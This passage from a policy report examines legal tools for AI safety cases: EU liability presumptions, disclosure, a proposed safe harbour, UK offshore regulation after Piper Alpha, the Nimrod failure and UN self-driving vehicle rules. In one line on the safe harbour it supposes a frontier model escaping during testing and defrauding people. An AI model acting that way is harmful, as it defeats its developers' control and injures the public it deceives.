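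The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. If a product breaches a mandatory requirement, the manufacturer must therefore show that the product was not defective, but the breach doesn't decide the case. The breach can concern record-keeping as well as design. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation.

This rule gives fixed requirements a further consequence. If the slow robot injures someone and the 10-metre test is only a voluntary standard, failing it does not trigger the presumption, although a court may still consider the failure. If the test is compulsory, the injured person can use the failure to trigger the presumption, provided that the requirement was meant to prevent that sort of collision. A general duty to avoid unreasonable risk is also compulsory, but proving a breach of it would take much the same evidence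 as proving the defect.

Technical complexity can also shift the burden of proof. A court has to presume a defect, a causal link or both if that complexity would make them excessively difficult for the injured person to prove, even after the manufacturer has disclosed evidence. The injured person still has to show that the defect or link is likely. According to the recitals, claimants in an AI case do not have to explain the system's specific characteristics to establish this difficulty.

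There is no opposite presumption, so a manufacturer cannot defeat a claim merely by showing that it followed a standard. It can escape liability if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. That defence fits cases where a rule required the defective feature, but it is much harder to apply to a harmonised standard, because the manufacturer was free to choose a safer design.

Manufacturers have several other defences, such as showing that they never put the product on the market or that the defect probably arose after it went on the market. They can't use the second defence if the defect came from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within their control. An AI developer that keeps updating its product therefore can't avoid liability by proving that the original version was safe.

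Another defence applies if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may exclude this defence under conditions that the directive sets. The test covers knowledge available at any time while the manufacturer controls the product, so a discovery made after release can defeat the defence. But a product is not defective merely because a better one comes out later.

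The directive gives a right to compensation only to natural persons, for injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. A company that suffers a cyberattack has to rely on contract or other national law. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules, but *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are divided.

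### Using a safety case against its author

A safety case can help an injured person sue the company that wrote it. Under the European Union's directive, someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can restrict access to trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present complicated material in an understandable form.

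Suppose the slow robot hits a worker carrying a large box. The safety case might show that the maker never tested the camera on people carrying boxes. It might also record a cheaper bumper, an engineer's objection, or an assumption about lighting that was false in that warehouse. Any of these could help the worker prove a defect. If the safety case lists boxes as a known problem, the maker also can't claim that the danger was impossible to discover.

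The same document can help the maker. Its test records may show that the robot behaved safely in the conditions of the accident, or that something else caused the injury. The maker's argument for accepting a remaining risk is more useful in a negligence claim, where the court asks whether the maker took reasonable care, than under strict liability, where the court asks what safety the public was entitled to expect.

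American courts also give each side broad access to the other's documents before trial. Legal privilege protects confidential legal advice, but normally not a safety analysis that engineers wrote for business reasons. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages after a Ford Pinto caught fire. Crash tests had revealed the danger to its fuel tank, and the evidence included Ford's internal estimates of the cost of fixing it. The documents were so damaging because they showed that Ford knew about the danger and the inexpensive remedies but sold the car without them.

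A company might decide it is safer not to write such things down. In its *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce (DIHK) objects, by contrast, that the new EU rules will require companies to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves from speculative requests for evidence. It also wants stronger protection for trade secrets.

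Keeping fewer records may not help much in Europe. The recitals allow courts to order a manufacturer to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has, and if it fails to disclose evidence, its product is presumed defective. Kierans and colleagues also cite nuclear security research in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough governance documentation can substantially reduce a company's liability.

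The larger danger is that developers will write vague safety cases that leave out the difficult evidence. Planning requirements create a similar problem, because a company may avoid looking for hazards that it would then have to fix. The law can stop developers from skipping the safety case by requiring one, and a regulator who reviews it before release can reject it if it omits obvious risks. To encourage candour, lawmakers could also bar claimants from using safety cases in court, but injured people would then lose evidence they might not be able to get elsewhere.

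### Safe harbours

A safe harbour gives developers more certainty by protecting them from some claims if they follow a named standard or hold a certificate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy researcher Dean Ball, proposes such a system for frontier AI developers in the United States.

A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer could apply to any one of them for certification. That body would audit the developer once a year, and the developer would be protected from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. Tort law, which includes negligence, is the part of civil law that compensates people for wrongful injury.

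The protection would not cover a developer's own use of its models, so a developer could face a claim if its model escaped during testing and defrauded people. A developer would also lose protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Statutes such as consumer protection laws would still apply.

Ball argues that ordinary tort law is a poor way to govern misuse of frontier models. Juries without technical expertise would in effect write the first safety rules, and those rules would cover whatever subjects happened to reach court through accidents. Almost any use of a general-purpose model might count as foreseeable, and claimants would tend to sue the richest company involved rather than the most responsible one. The tort system is also expensive to run. Ball reports that victims receive roughly half of the money awarded, compared with an estimated 85 percent under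 the American compensation programme for vaccine injuries.

Kierans and colleagues suggest that AI companies should remain responsible for misuse, just as nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if they failed to take adequate security measures. But they support certification linked to a cap on liability, citing the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident. Victims can still recover money up to the cap, whereas a full safe harbour leaves them without a tort claim against the developer.

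California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced a bill with a similar idea in 2025. The bill, SB 813, proposed private certification bodies for AI. Early versions would have helped certified developers defend themselves against claims for personal injury or property damage.

A major objection to a safe harbour is that it can keep protecting a developer after the knowledge behind its certificate is out of date. Suppose a developer passes its audit in January. In March, researchers publish a simple way to bypass its safeguards, and in June a criminal uses it to attack a hospital. The developer still meets the published standard, so its certificate remains valid. In an ordinary negligence claim, the hospital could argue that a reasonable developer would have responded in April. Under the safe harbour, the hospital would have to prove something worse, such as recklessness or gross negligence.

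Annual audits look slow compared with the technology's progress. At the pace Trout and colleagues estimate, the length of tasks AI agents can complete grows eightfold in the year between audits.

Ball's safeguards only partly address this. The private body can withdraw a certificate for non-compliance, but a developer may comply fully with a standard that has become inadequate. The government commission can revoke the private body's licence if the body behaves negligently, and every developer the body certified then loses protection. Ball intends this to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, but the penalty is so broad that the commission might hesitate to use it over one outdated test.

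One of Ball's alternatives is more promising. Certification could create a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care, either for all claims or only for very large losses, such as property damage above $500 million. The hospital could then use the March research to rebut that presumption. Ball warns that weaker protection would persuade fewer developers to join. Lawmakers could also make the protection lapse when a developer substantially changes its model or learns of a serious danger that its safety case doesn't address.

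The proposal lets the private bodies choose their methods, so one of them could certify developers based on safety cases. A developer that none of these bodies would certify could still release its model, but it would face ordinary tort claims.

| Device | What the developer shows | Who then has to prove what | Can a developer depart from the standard and rely on a safety case? |
|---|---|---|---|
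| Presumption of conformity | The product meets a harmonised standard | An authority has to show that the product fails the standard or the legal requirement | Yes, but without the presumption, and sometimes with a more demanding assessment |
| Approved code of practice | It observed the code or met the duty another way | If prosecutors prove a departure, the defendant has to satisfy the court that it complied by other means | Yes |
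| State-of-the-art clause | Its methods reach the level that the law names | Depends on the statute and the type of proceedings | Yes, if its methods reach that level; following an outdated standard may not be enough |
| Negligence | It took reasonable care, with standards as evidence | The claimant has to prove a lack of reasonable care and a causal link to the harm | Yes; following the standard is not always enough |
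| Safe harbour, as Ball proposes | It holds a valid certificate | The claimant has to show that the protection does not apply, for example because of gross negligence | Only if a licensed body accepts the safety case; otherwise ordinary tort law applies |

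## The legal duty to make a safety case, and how it has worked in older industries

A safety case can help a developer rebut a prosecution or defend a negligence claim, but the laws described so far do not require the developer to write one. British law requires safety cases in several dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues date their formal introduction to 1965, in the nuclear industry. The rules for offshore oil and gas are a useful model because they cover every stage, from the first submission to the penalty for ignoring an accepted safety case.

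### From Piper Alpha to a legal duty

On 6 July 1988, gas condensate leaked from a pump on Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, and exploded. The night shift had started the pump without knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipelines, which fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990 with 106 recommendations. According to Barrell (1992), the central ones were that operators should develop effective safety management systems, prepare a safety case for each installation and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. Responsibility for offshore safety also moved to HSE, the workplace safety regulator, which set up an Offshore Safety Division in April 1991.

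The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992 and gave existing platforms time to comply. Operating without an accepted safety case would become an offence only after November 1995, according to *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* (Hudson, 1994). HSE used the interval to learn how to judge safety cases. *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1994) reported that HSE and the industry agreed on 61 priority cases, including at least one from each North Sea operator, so that HSE's comments on them could improve later cases.

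### What the offshore regulations require

The current rules are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), which also cover carbon capture and offshore hydrogen. They make one party responsible for each installation. This is the operator for a production platform and the owner for other installations, such as mobile drilling rigs.

The operator of a new platform first sends the regulator a design notification, early enough to change the design in response to comments. It must then submit the safety case at least six months before operations begin. A rig owner must submit one at least three months before moving the rig into British waters to work. Neither may operate until the regulator accepts the safety case. For oil and gas, the regulator is HSE acting jointly with the Secretary of State.

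The safety case has to demonstrate that:

- the company's management system is adequate to ensure that it complies with safety law and manages its contractors satisfactorily
- the company has adequate arrangements for auditing that system
- it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident
- it has evaluated the risks and has taken, or will take, suitable measures to control them

A major accident includes any fire, explosion or loss of well control with significant potential to kill or seriously injure someone.

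HSE explains how it judges these documents in *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, which it issued in 2006 for an earlier version of the regulations. The safety case has to be self-contained, so a company can't move essential parts of the argument into other documents. The company also has to consider a range of further safety measures, analyse the benefit of each and evaluate whether it is reasonably practicable. This makes it harder for a company to just describe its existing equipment and declare it sufficient.

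The company must also appoint an independent verifier to examine the parts of the installation, including computer programs, whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident. If the verifier has reservations about the list of those parts, the company must record and consider those reservations before submitting the safety case.

Acceptance means the regulator judges that the arrangements are likely to achieve compliance if the company carries them out as described. It doesn't certify that the platform is safe, and it gives the company no safe harbour. If an activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident, the company still has to reduce that risk to as low as is reasonably practicable, suspending the activity if necessary. It then has 24 hours to tell the regulator what it has done.

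The company must also revise an accepted safety case when the installation changes materially, and the revision has no effect until the regulator accepts it. The company normally has to submit the revision three months in advance. Even if nothing changes, it must review the whole document at least every five years and send the regulator a summary of the results.

The regulator can direct a company to revise its safety case, but has to explain why and allow at least 28 days. If the regulator doesn't accept the revision, it can suspend the safety case, and the installation then has to stop operating. The company can appeal to the Secretary of State, but the decision stays in force during the appeal.

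The regulations also make it an offence to depart from the procedures in an accepted safety case that may affect safety or the environment. A company has a defence if following the procedure would not have been in the best interests of people's health and safety and there was too little time to revise the safety case. It also has a defence if someone else's failure to cooperate caused the breach and the company took all reasonable precautions. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine or both.

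This offence partly answers the objection that general duties are hard to enforce. If a safety case says that the crew tests the fire pumps every week, an inspector can check the test log without judging the whole argument again, much as if Parliament had written a fixed requirement for that one platform. But a company has a reason to promise as little as possible. If the safety case says only that the crew tests the pumps "regularly", the inspector has almost nothing to enforce, so the regulator has to insist on specific commitments before it accepts the document.

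Companies must also help prepare and revise standards and guidance on best practice, in consultation with the regulator. What one company learns from its own safety case can therefore reach the rest of the industry.

### How much safety is enough

The 1992 regulations required a safety case to show that the company had reduced risks to the lowest level that was reasonably practicable. The 2005 version replaced this with a requirement to show compliance with safety law, and it dropped a specific requirement for quantified risk assessment. HSE denied that these changes lowered the level of safety companies had to demonstrate, because the Health and Safety at Work Act already requires them to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE treats that standard as the same test as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*.

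The test comes from a Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Edwards, a coal miner, died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed, and his widow sued. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. As CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains, the owner could escape liability only by proving that securing them was not reasonably practicable.

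Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it. The owner succeeds only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk being insignificant beside the sacrifice. The owner therefore still has to take a measure whose burden slightly outweighs its benefit.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004) turns this into a formula. A company can reject a measure if:

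Costs ÷ Benefits > 1 × DF

DF, the disproportion factor, starts at 1 and rises with the circumstances. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and 10 for high risks to the public.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an explosion on a platform would kill 50 workers. A blast wall would cut the annual chance of those deaths from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000. The platform will operate for another 20 years, so the wall would prevent 0.4 deaths on average (0.0004 × 50 × 20). If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £800,000.

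If a wall costs £2 million, the ratio of cost to benefit is 2.5, so with a disproportion factor of 3 the company has to build it. If the wall costs £12 million, the ratio is 15 and the company can refuse. Under Judge Hand's formula for negligence, the company could refuse at either price, because both exceed the expected loss the wall would prevent.

The legal test can require different measures over time without anyone amending the law. If a new building method reduces the price of the wall from £12 million to £2 million, the company has to reconsider whether to build it.

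Many decisions don't need this arithmetic. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would be proportionate. For familiar hazards, inspectors usually start from recognised good practice, which HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* says can come from several written sources, including approved codes. A published standard can therefore settle much of the argument about familiar hazards, so the company can concentrate on hazards that no standard covers. For those hazards, the calculation is only as reliable as the estimated probabilities. In the example, if the explosion were ten times more likely both with and without the wall, the £12 million wall would have a ratio of 1.5 and the company would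 have to build it.

### Has the regime made offshore work safer?

In the foreword to HSE's 2006 assessment principles, the head of its offshore division reported substantial improvements in risk management and a fall in incidents. He believed that the 1992 regulations and the regime around them had "played a significant part". He gave no figures, and he was responsible for running the regime.

A comparison of leaks before and after the change would be more informative, because leaks are much more common than disasters. But HSE's database of offshore hydrocarbon releases, which Cullen had recommended, only began in October 1992, so it can show a trend under the new regime but has no earlier data for comparison.

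Large disasters are too rare to show whether the safety case regulations made British offshore installations safer. Drilling in British waters began in 1964, and in the 24 years to 1988 one accident on an installation killed more than 100 people. No accident on that scale happened in the 30 years after the regulations took effect in 1993. Even if the underlying rate had stayed at one every 24 years, the chance of 30 years without one would have been about 29 percent.

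After Piper Alpha, the industry also got a new regulator, new rules on fires and pipeline valves, and a powerful reason to spend money on safety. The record is consistent with safety cases having helped, but their effect can't be separated from the effects of these other changes.

*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) describes the evidence for the value of safety cases in other industries as poor, although all three researchers work in a leading centre of safety case research at the University of York. The main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews, and reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and few would pay to develop the same system twice for a controlled comparison.

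They add that most other safety methods lack good evidence too. They think the useful approach is to compare a safety case regime with an alternative, such as detailed standards for one type of product. Buhl and colleagues note that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. This is weak evidence, because people can sincerely value a method that makes them feel more confident without making anyone safer.

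### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The fire most likely started when fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod with the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

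An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, published in October 2009, concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the review's judgment that BAE Systems' safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, but presented the task to its customer as complete. QinetiQ approved the work without checking it properly.

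Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. People treated the safety case as a way to document that belief, so they had little reason to investigate hazards that might contradict it.

His review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, easier to understand and more useful to the people who operate the equipment. It also recommended that companies write them in-house where possible, with effort in proportion to the risk. He proposed calling them "risk cases", to remind the people writing them that their job was to manage risk. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. The ministry did accept the need for an independent airworthiness regulator and set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

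The Nimrod had several of the protections that a law might require, including a documented safety argument, a customer with technical staff and an outside adviser. None of them worked, because each organisation relied on another to do the checking. A statute therefore has to require an independent reviewer and specify what the reviewer must examine.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that the method itself leads to failures like this. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Leveson thinks safety engineers add most value by trying to show how the system could cause harm.

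The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a related problem, a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. It also says the Nimrod report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. This goes further than Haddon-Cave, who blamed the way people had prepared the Nimrod safety case and wanted better safety cases in future.

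The bias may also spread to the regulator. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on the System Safety Mailing List, the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern that officials adopt the mindset of the company whose evidence they should challenge. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked in reply why civil aviation didn't suffer badly from the same bias. American aviation relies on designated engineering representatives, who approve designs on the regulator's behalf and often work for the manufacturer.

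That comparison has looked weaker since the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, after which a congressional investigation criticised the American regulator for delegating too much to Boeing's own employees. But the criticism supports Ladkin's underlying point that the problem isn't limited to safety cases. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, from the same mailing list, a practitioner reports that companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and safety case regulators. He sees no systematic difference in how assessors approach them, although this is one person's experience.

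Another message in that discussion points out that a flawed argument doesn't prove that a system is dangerous. Some systems with poor safety cases turn out to be acceptably safe. A regulator that rejects every weak argument will therefore delay some good products. That delay does real harm, but usually less than accepting a system that could kill many people.

Habli and colleagues reject some of the criticism because it assumes that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias. The practical response is to have someone else challenge the argument and to require the author to answer the objections in writing.

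### American experience

The United States considered the offshore model after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. The presidential commission on the disaster recommended an approach similar to the North Sea safety case. In a 2011 article, *Lessons from the North Sea*, the law professor Rena Steinzor warned against importing it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) summarises the central objection, which is that the value of a safety case depends on the surrounding regulatory culture.

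The British regulator can refuse to accept a safety case, demand more information and stop an installation from operating, and the courts expect a company to justify rejecting any safety measure. A country that required safety cases without giving its regulator those powers, or enough experts to use them, would mostly get more paperwork.

The American offshore regulator chose a more limited reform. In October 2010 it took a voluntary industry standard on safety management systems, API Recommended Practice 75, and made it compulsory. Companies had to have such a system and audit it, but they didn't have to argue that each installation was safe and wait for the regulator to accept the argument. This was easier to introduce because the standard already existed, but it regulated the company's process more than the result.

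The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted safety cases for one product, the infusion pump, which delivers drugs and nutrients into a patient's body. A fault can cause a fatal overdose. Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The agency recommended, in draft guidance in 2010 and final guidance in 2014, that manufacturers submit an assurance case when they seek clearance for a new or changed pump.

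FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, so they may use another approach that satisfies the law. But a manufacturer needs the agency's clearance to sell the pump, which gives it a strong reason to do what the reviewers expect. The guidance also lists known types of hazard, including software errors, electrical faults and user mistakes, and the manufacturer has to argue that its design deals with them. The list makes familiar dangers harder to overlook while leaving the manufacturer free to choose a remedy.

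The FDA could write that list because it had thousands of reports about similar products. A standards body, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, also published guidance on how to write the assurance cases. For a new kind of AI system, regulators would have fewer past failures to draw on, so the developer would have to do more of the search itself.

### What a statute has to contain

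If a law only required developers to "prepare a safety case", they could easily comply by writing a document that changes nothing. The offshore regulations contain most of the provisions that make the duty effective.

| Provision | Offshore rule | Likely problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| One responsible party | The platform's operator or the rig's owner | Each company assumes that another has dealt with a hazard |
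| A required level of safety | Reduce risks as low as is reasonably practicable | A well-written document passes, however dangerous the product |
| Review before use | No operation until the regulator accepts the safety case | The regulator has to withdraw a product that people already depend on |
| Independent examination | A verifier examines critical equipment, and the company records any reservations | The author's assumptions go unchallenged |
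| A duty to follow the safety case | Departing from its safety procedures is an offence | The company files the document and forgets it |
| Set occasions for revision | Material changes, the regulator's direction and a review at least every five years | The argument describes a product that no longer exists |
| Power to stop the activity | The regulator can suspend a safety case, and an appeal doesn't delay this | A company can keep operating while it argues |

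In light of Nimrod and Leveson's criticism, the statute should also require the author to report failed tests, unresolved hazards and the strongest objections from its own staff and outside reviewers, with a response to each. Withholding this evidence should be a separate offence, to offset the incentive to overlook hazards that are expensive to fix.

The legislature also has to fund enough expert reviewers and give them time to learn. HSE had more than two years between the start of the 1992 regulations and the final deadline for existing platforms, and it used its first reviews to improve the later ones. An AI regulator could likewise begin by reviewing one model from each developer.

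The offshore timetable would not suit AI. A platform may operate for decades without a fundamental change, so a five-year review and three months' notice of a material change are workable. An AI developer may update a model several times in three months. An AI statute would need to define which changes require the regulator's acceptance in advance, such as giving the model new tools or removing a safeguard. It would also need to allow the developer to make minor changes within limits the regulator has already accepted.

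## Self-driving vehicles, where the law now asks for a safety case

Self-driving vehicles also change with every software update. Even so, on 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted two sets of rules that make a safety case central to the law on these vehicles. The rules are the fullest example so far of a legal duty to write a safety case for a particular AI product.

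The rules apply to automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that do the driving. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that they cover systems that can perform the whole driving task within conditions the manufacturer defines, such as certain roads, speeds and weather (the "operational design domain"). Adaptive cruise control is therefore not covered, but a driverless taxi is, and so is a car that drives itself on motorways and sometimes hands control back to a person.

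### A binding regulation and a template

The forum wrote two texts because countries control vehicle safety in two ways. In the European Union and Japan, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects afterwards.

UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles in advance. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer doesn't have to defend the same safety case to every authority. Each country therefore relies on the competence of the others' authorities. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records a January meeting at which Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on authorities' competence also applied to countries that merely receive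 an approval. The British delegate replied that they applied only to the authority granting it.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has much the same technical content but does not provide for approvals. Its parties include the United States, China and Canada, and each decides how to put the text into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that concludes it cannot do so has to explain why in writing. Countries can also set stricter rules. China told the January meeting that its national regulation would build on the global text with more detailed provisions.

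Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the contracting parties on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the new rules would enter into force in about a month.

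### How safe the vehicle has to be

The draft of the Regulation quoted in the British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) requires the system to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". These duties are general, and the more specific requirements on driving are almost as open-ended. In the January draft of the global text, quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the system "shall comply with traffic rules" and its driving "shall not cause collisions". If it cannot avoid a collision, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity".

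An older UN rule shows what a fixed requirement would look like. Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. When a slower vehicle pulls in ahead, the car has to avoid a collision if:

TTC > v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35

TTC is the time to collision, the number of seconds before the vehicles would touch if neither changed speed, and v is the difference between their speeds in metres per second. The formula assumes that the automated car brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the car is travelling 10 metres per second faster than the other vehicle, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The car must therefore cope with a driver who pulls in 15 metres ahead, provided the sideways movement was visible for long enough, but not with one who pulls in 8 metres ahead.

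Engineers could write that formula because only a few things can happen in a motorway lane. A self-driving taxi in a city centre meets cyclists, roadworks, police officers waving traffic through red lights and children behind parked vans. Even a very large set of formulas would miss some situations.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the American car industry, supported adoption of the global text but objected to much of its wording. It argues that the comparison with a competent and careful driver has no defined baseline and no method for showing equivalence. It also thinks cars could not meet a ban on causing collisions, because sensors can be obscured, other people behave unpredictably and braking takes time. It would prefer a duty to avoid unreasonable risk.

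The objection to the absolute wording has some merit, but a ban on *causing* collisions is narrower than a ban on having them. A car that another driver hits from behind did not obviously cause the collision. The more serious difficulty is that somebody has to decide what caused each collision, so the ban works as a general duty despite being worded as a fixed requirement.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, shares the industry's concern that comparison with a human driver is insufficient without objective criteria. It says that without them, manufacturers can't certify compliance and NHTSA can't check it. The two organisations want different things from those criteria.

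### What the manufacturer has to prepare

The manufacturer must first have a safety management system, which is its set of processes for finding, reducing and monitoring risk across all its products. According to Sidley, the system covers development, production and use on the road, with periodic independent audits, both internal and external.

The safety case covers a particular automated driving feature. It has to define the operational design domain, identify the hazards, explain how the design deals with them and argue that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Consumer Reports welcomes the requirement to have both a safety case and a management system, since a document written once would go out of date as the manufacturer updated its software or expanded into new areas. The management system is supposed to detect such changes and prompt the manufacturer to revise the argument.

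A driverless shuttle might run in one town at up to 40 kilometres per hour and stop operating when it snows. Its maker might claim that the shuttle gives way safely to cyclists at junctions. The evidence could include thousands of simulated encounters, a few hundred on a test track and several months of supervised driving in the town. In its argument, the maker has to explain why those encounters represent the cyclists the shuttle will meet, including those without lights, and what happens if a sensor fails halfway across the junction. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists late changes proposed for the global text. One would require manufacturers to describe how each feature responds to failures, for example by relying on backup equipment or switching off some driving functions.

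Simulation will supply much of the evidence, because a test track can't reproduce every rare event. But a simulator that renders rain badly may overstate how well a camera performs. The rules therefore require manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible, and the late changes would make them document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls these provisions extremely prescriptive because they cover the qualifications of individual staff. It also complains that they don't specify how much validation is sufficient, so testing could go on without end. The complaint about staff is reasonable, because a qualified engineer can still build a poor simulator. An assessor would learn more from comparing simulated and real braking on the same manoeuvres. The missing threshold is harder to fix, because the amount of testing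 needed depends on the roads, the speed and the design. This variation is the main reason for having a safety case.

The safety case is harder to write for some new designs, known as end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole task from perception to decision. A Japanese paper of October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, notes that such models offer limited insight into their decisions, that their behaviour can be hard to reproduce and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. The maker of a conventional system, much like the maker of the warehouse robot, can argue in stages that the sensors detect the cyclist in time, the planner chooses to stop and the brakes work. With an end-to-end model the first two stages merge, so the maker has to rely more on tests of the whole vehicle and on what happens after release.

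### Assessment and monitoring

Under Regulation No. 185, the approval authority reviews the management system and evaluates the safety case. According to Inside Global Tech, regulators will also audit the manufacturer's analysis of driving scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. The authority can also run confirmatory tests to spot-check the manufacturer's evidence. A few runs on a track couldn't establish the safety of a vehicle that will drive millions of kilometres, but they can expose a false claim. If the maker reports that the shuttle always stops for unlit cyclists and it hits a dummy on the second run, the authority has good reason to distrust the rest of the maker's evidence.

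The instructions to authorities have gaps. In a paper circulated in September 2026 and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Two authorities could therefore follow the text and still examine the same safety case differently. The drafting group was already planning amendments that autumn, and a guidance document dated 13 November covers how safety cases should be structured and what evidence authorities should expect.

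After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in service, notify the authority promptly of critical occurrences, report other significant events soon afterwards and submit periodic reports on broader trends. It must also use what it learns to refine its hazard analysis. If the shuttle's safety case assumes that cyclists rarely ride on the pavement, but the vehicles meet them there every day, the manufacturer now has the evidence to correct that assumption.

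Manufacturers and consumer advocates disagree about crash reporting requirements. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects to a threshold based on medical attention, which could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. It also objects to treating towing as a sign of a serious crash, because minor sensor damage can leave an automated car undrivable. Consumer Reports wants more information about each crash, including whether the vehicle had left its operational design domain and whether a remote operator was involved. It also wants companies to report miles driven, because a crash count is a poor measure of safety without mileage.

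Crashes are rare enough that regulators would like earlier warnings. European Commission research presented in October 2026 tested whether measurements of ordinary driving could provide them, using an American data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. One measure, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Time to collision scored 0.832. The results are promising but concern human drivers. An automated car might keep a safe distance and still crash for another reason, such as failing to recognise an overturned lorry.

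### What the rules still fix

Every vehicle must carry a data storage system for automated driving, which records safety-related information. The data must be protected against manipulation, retrievable through an electronic interface and available in standard formats. The manufacturer must also supply whatever an investigator needs to interpret the data. A late amendment to the global text requires images to be recorded from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.

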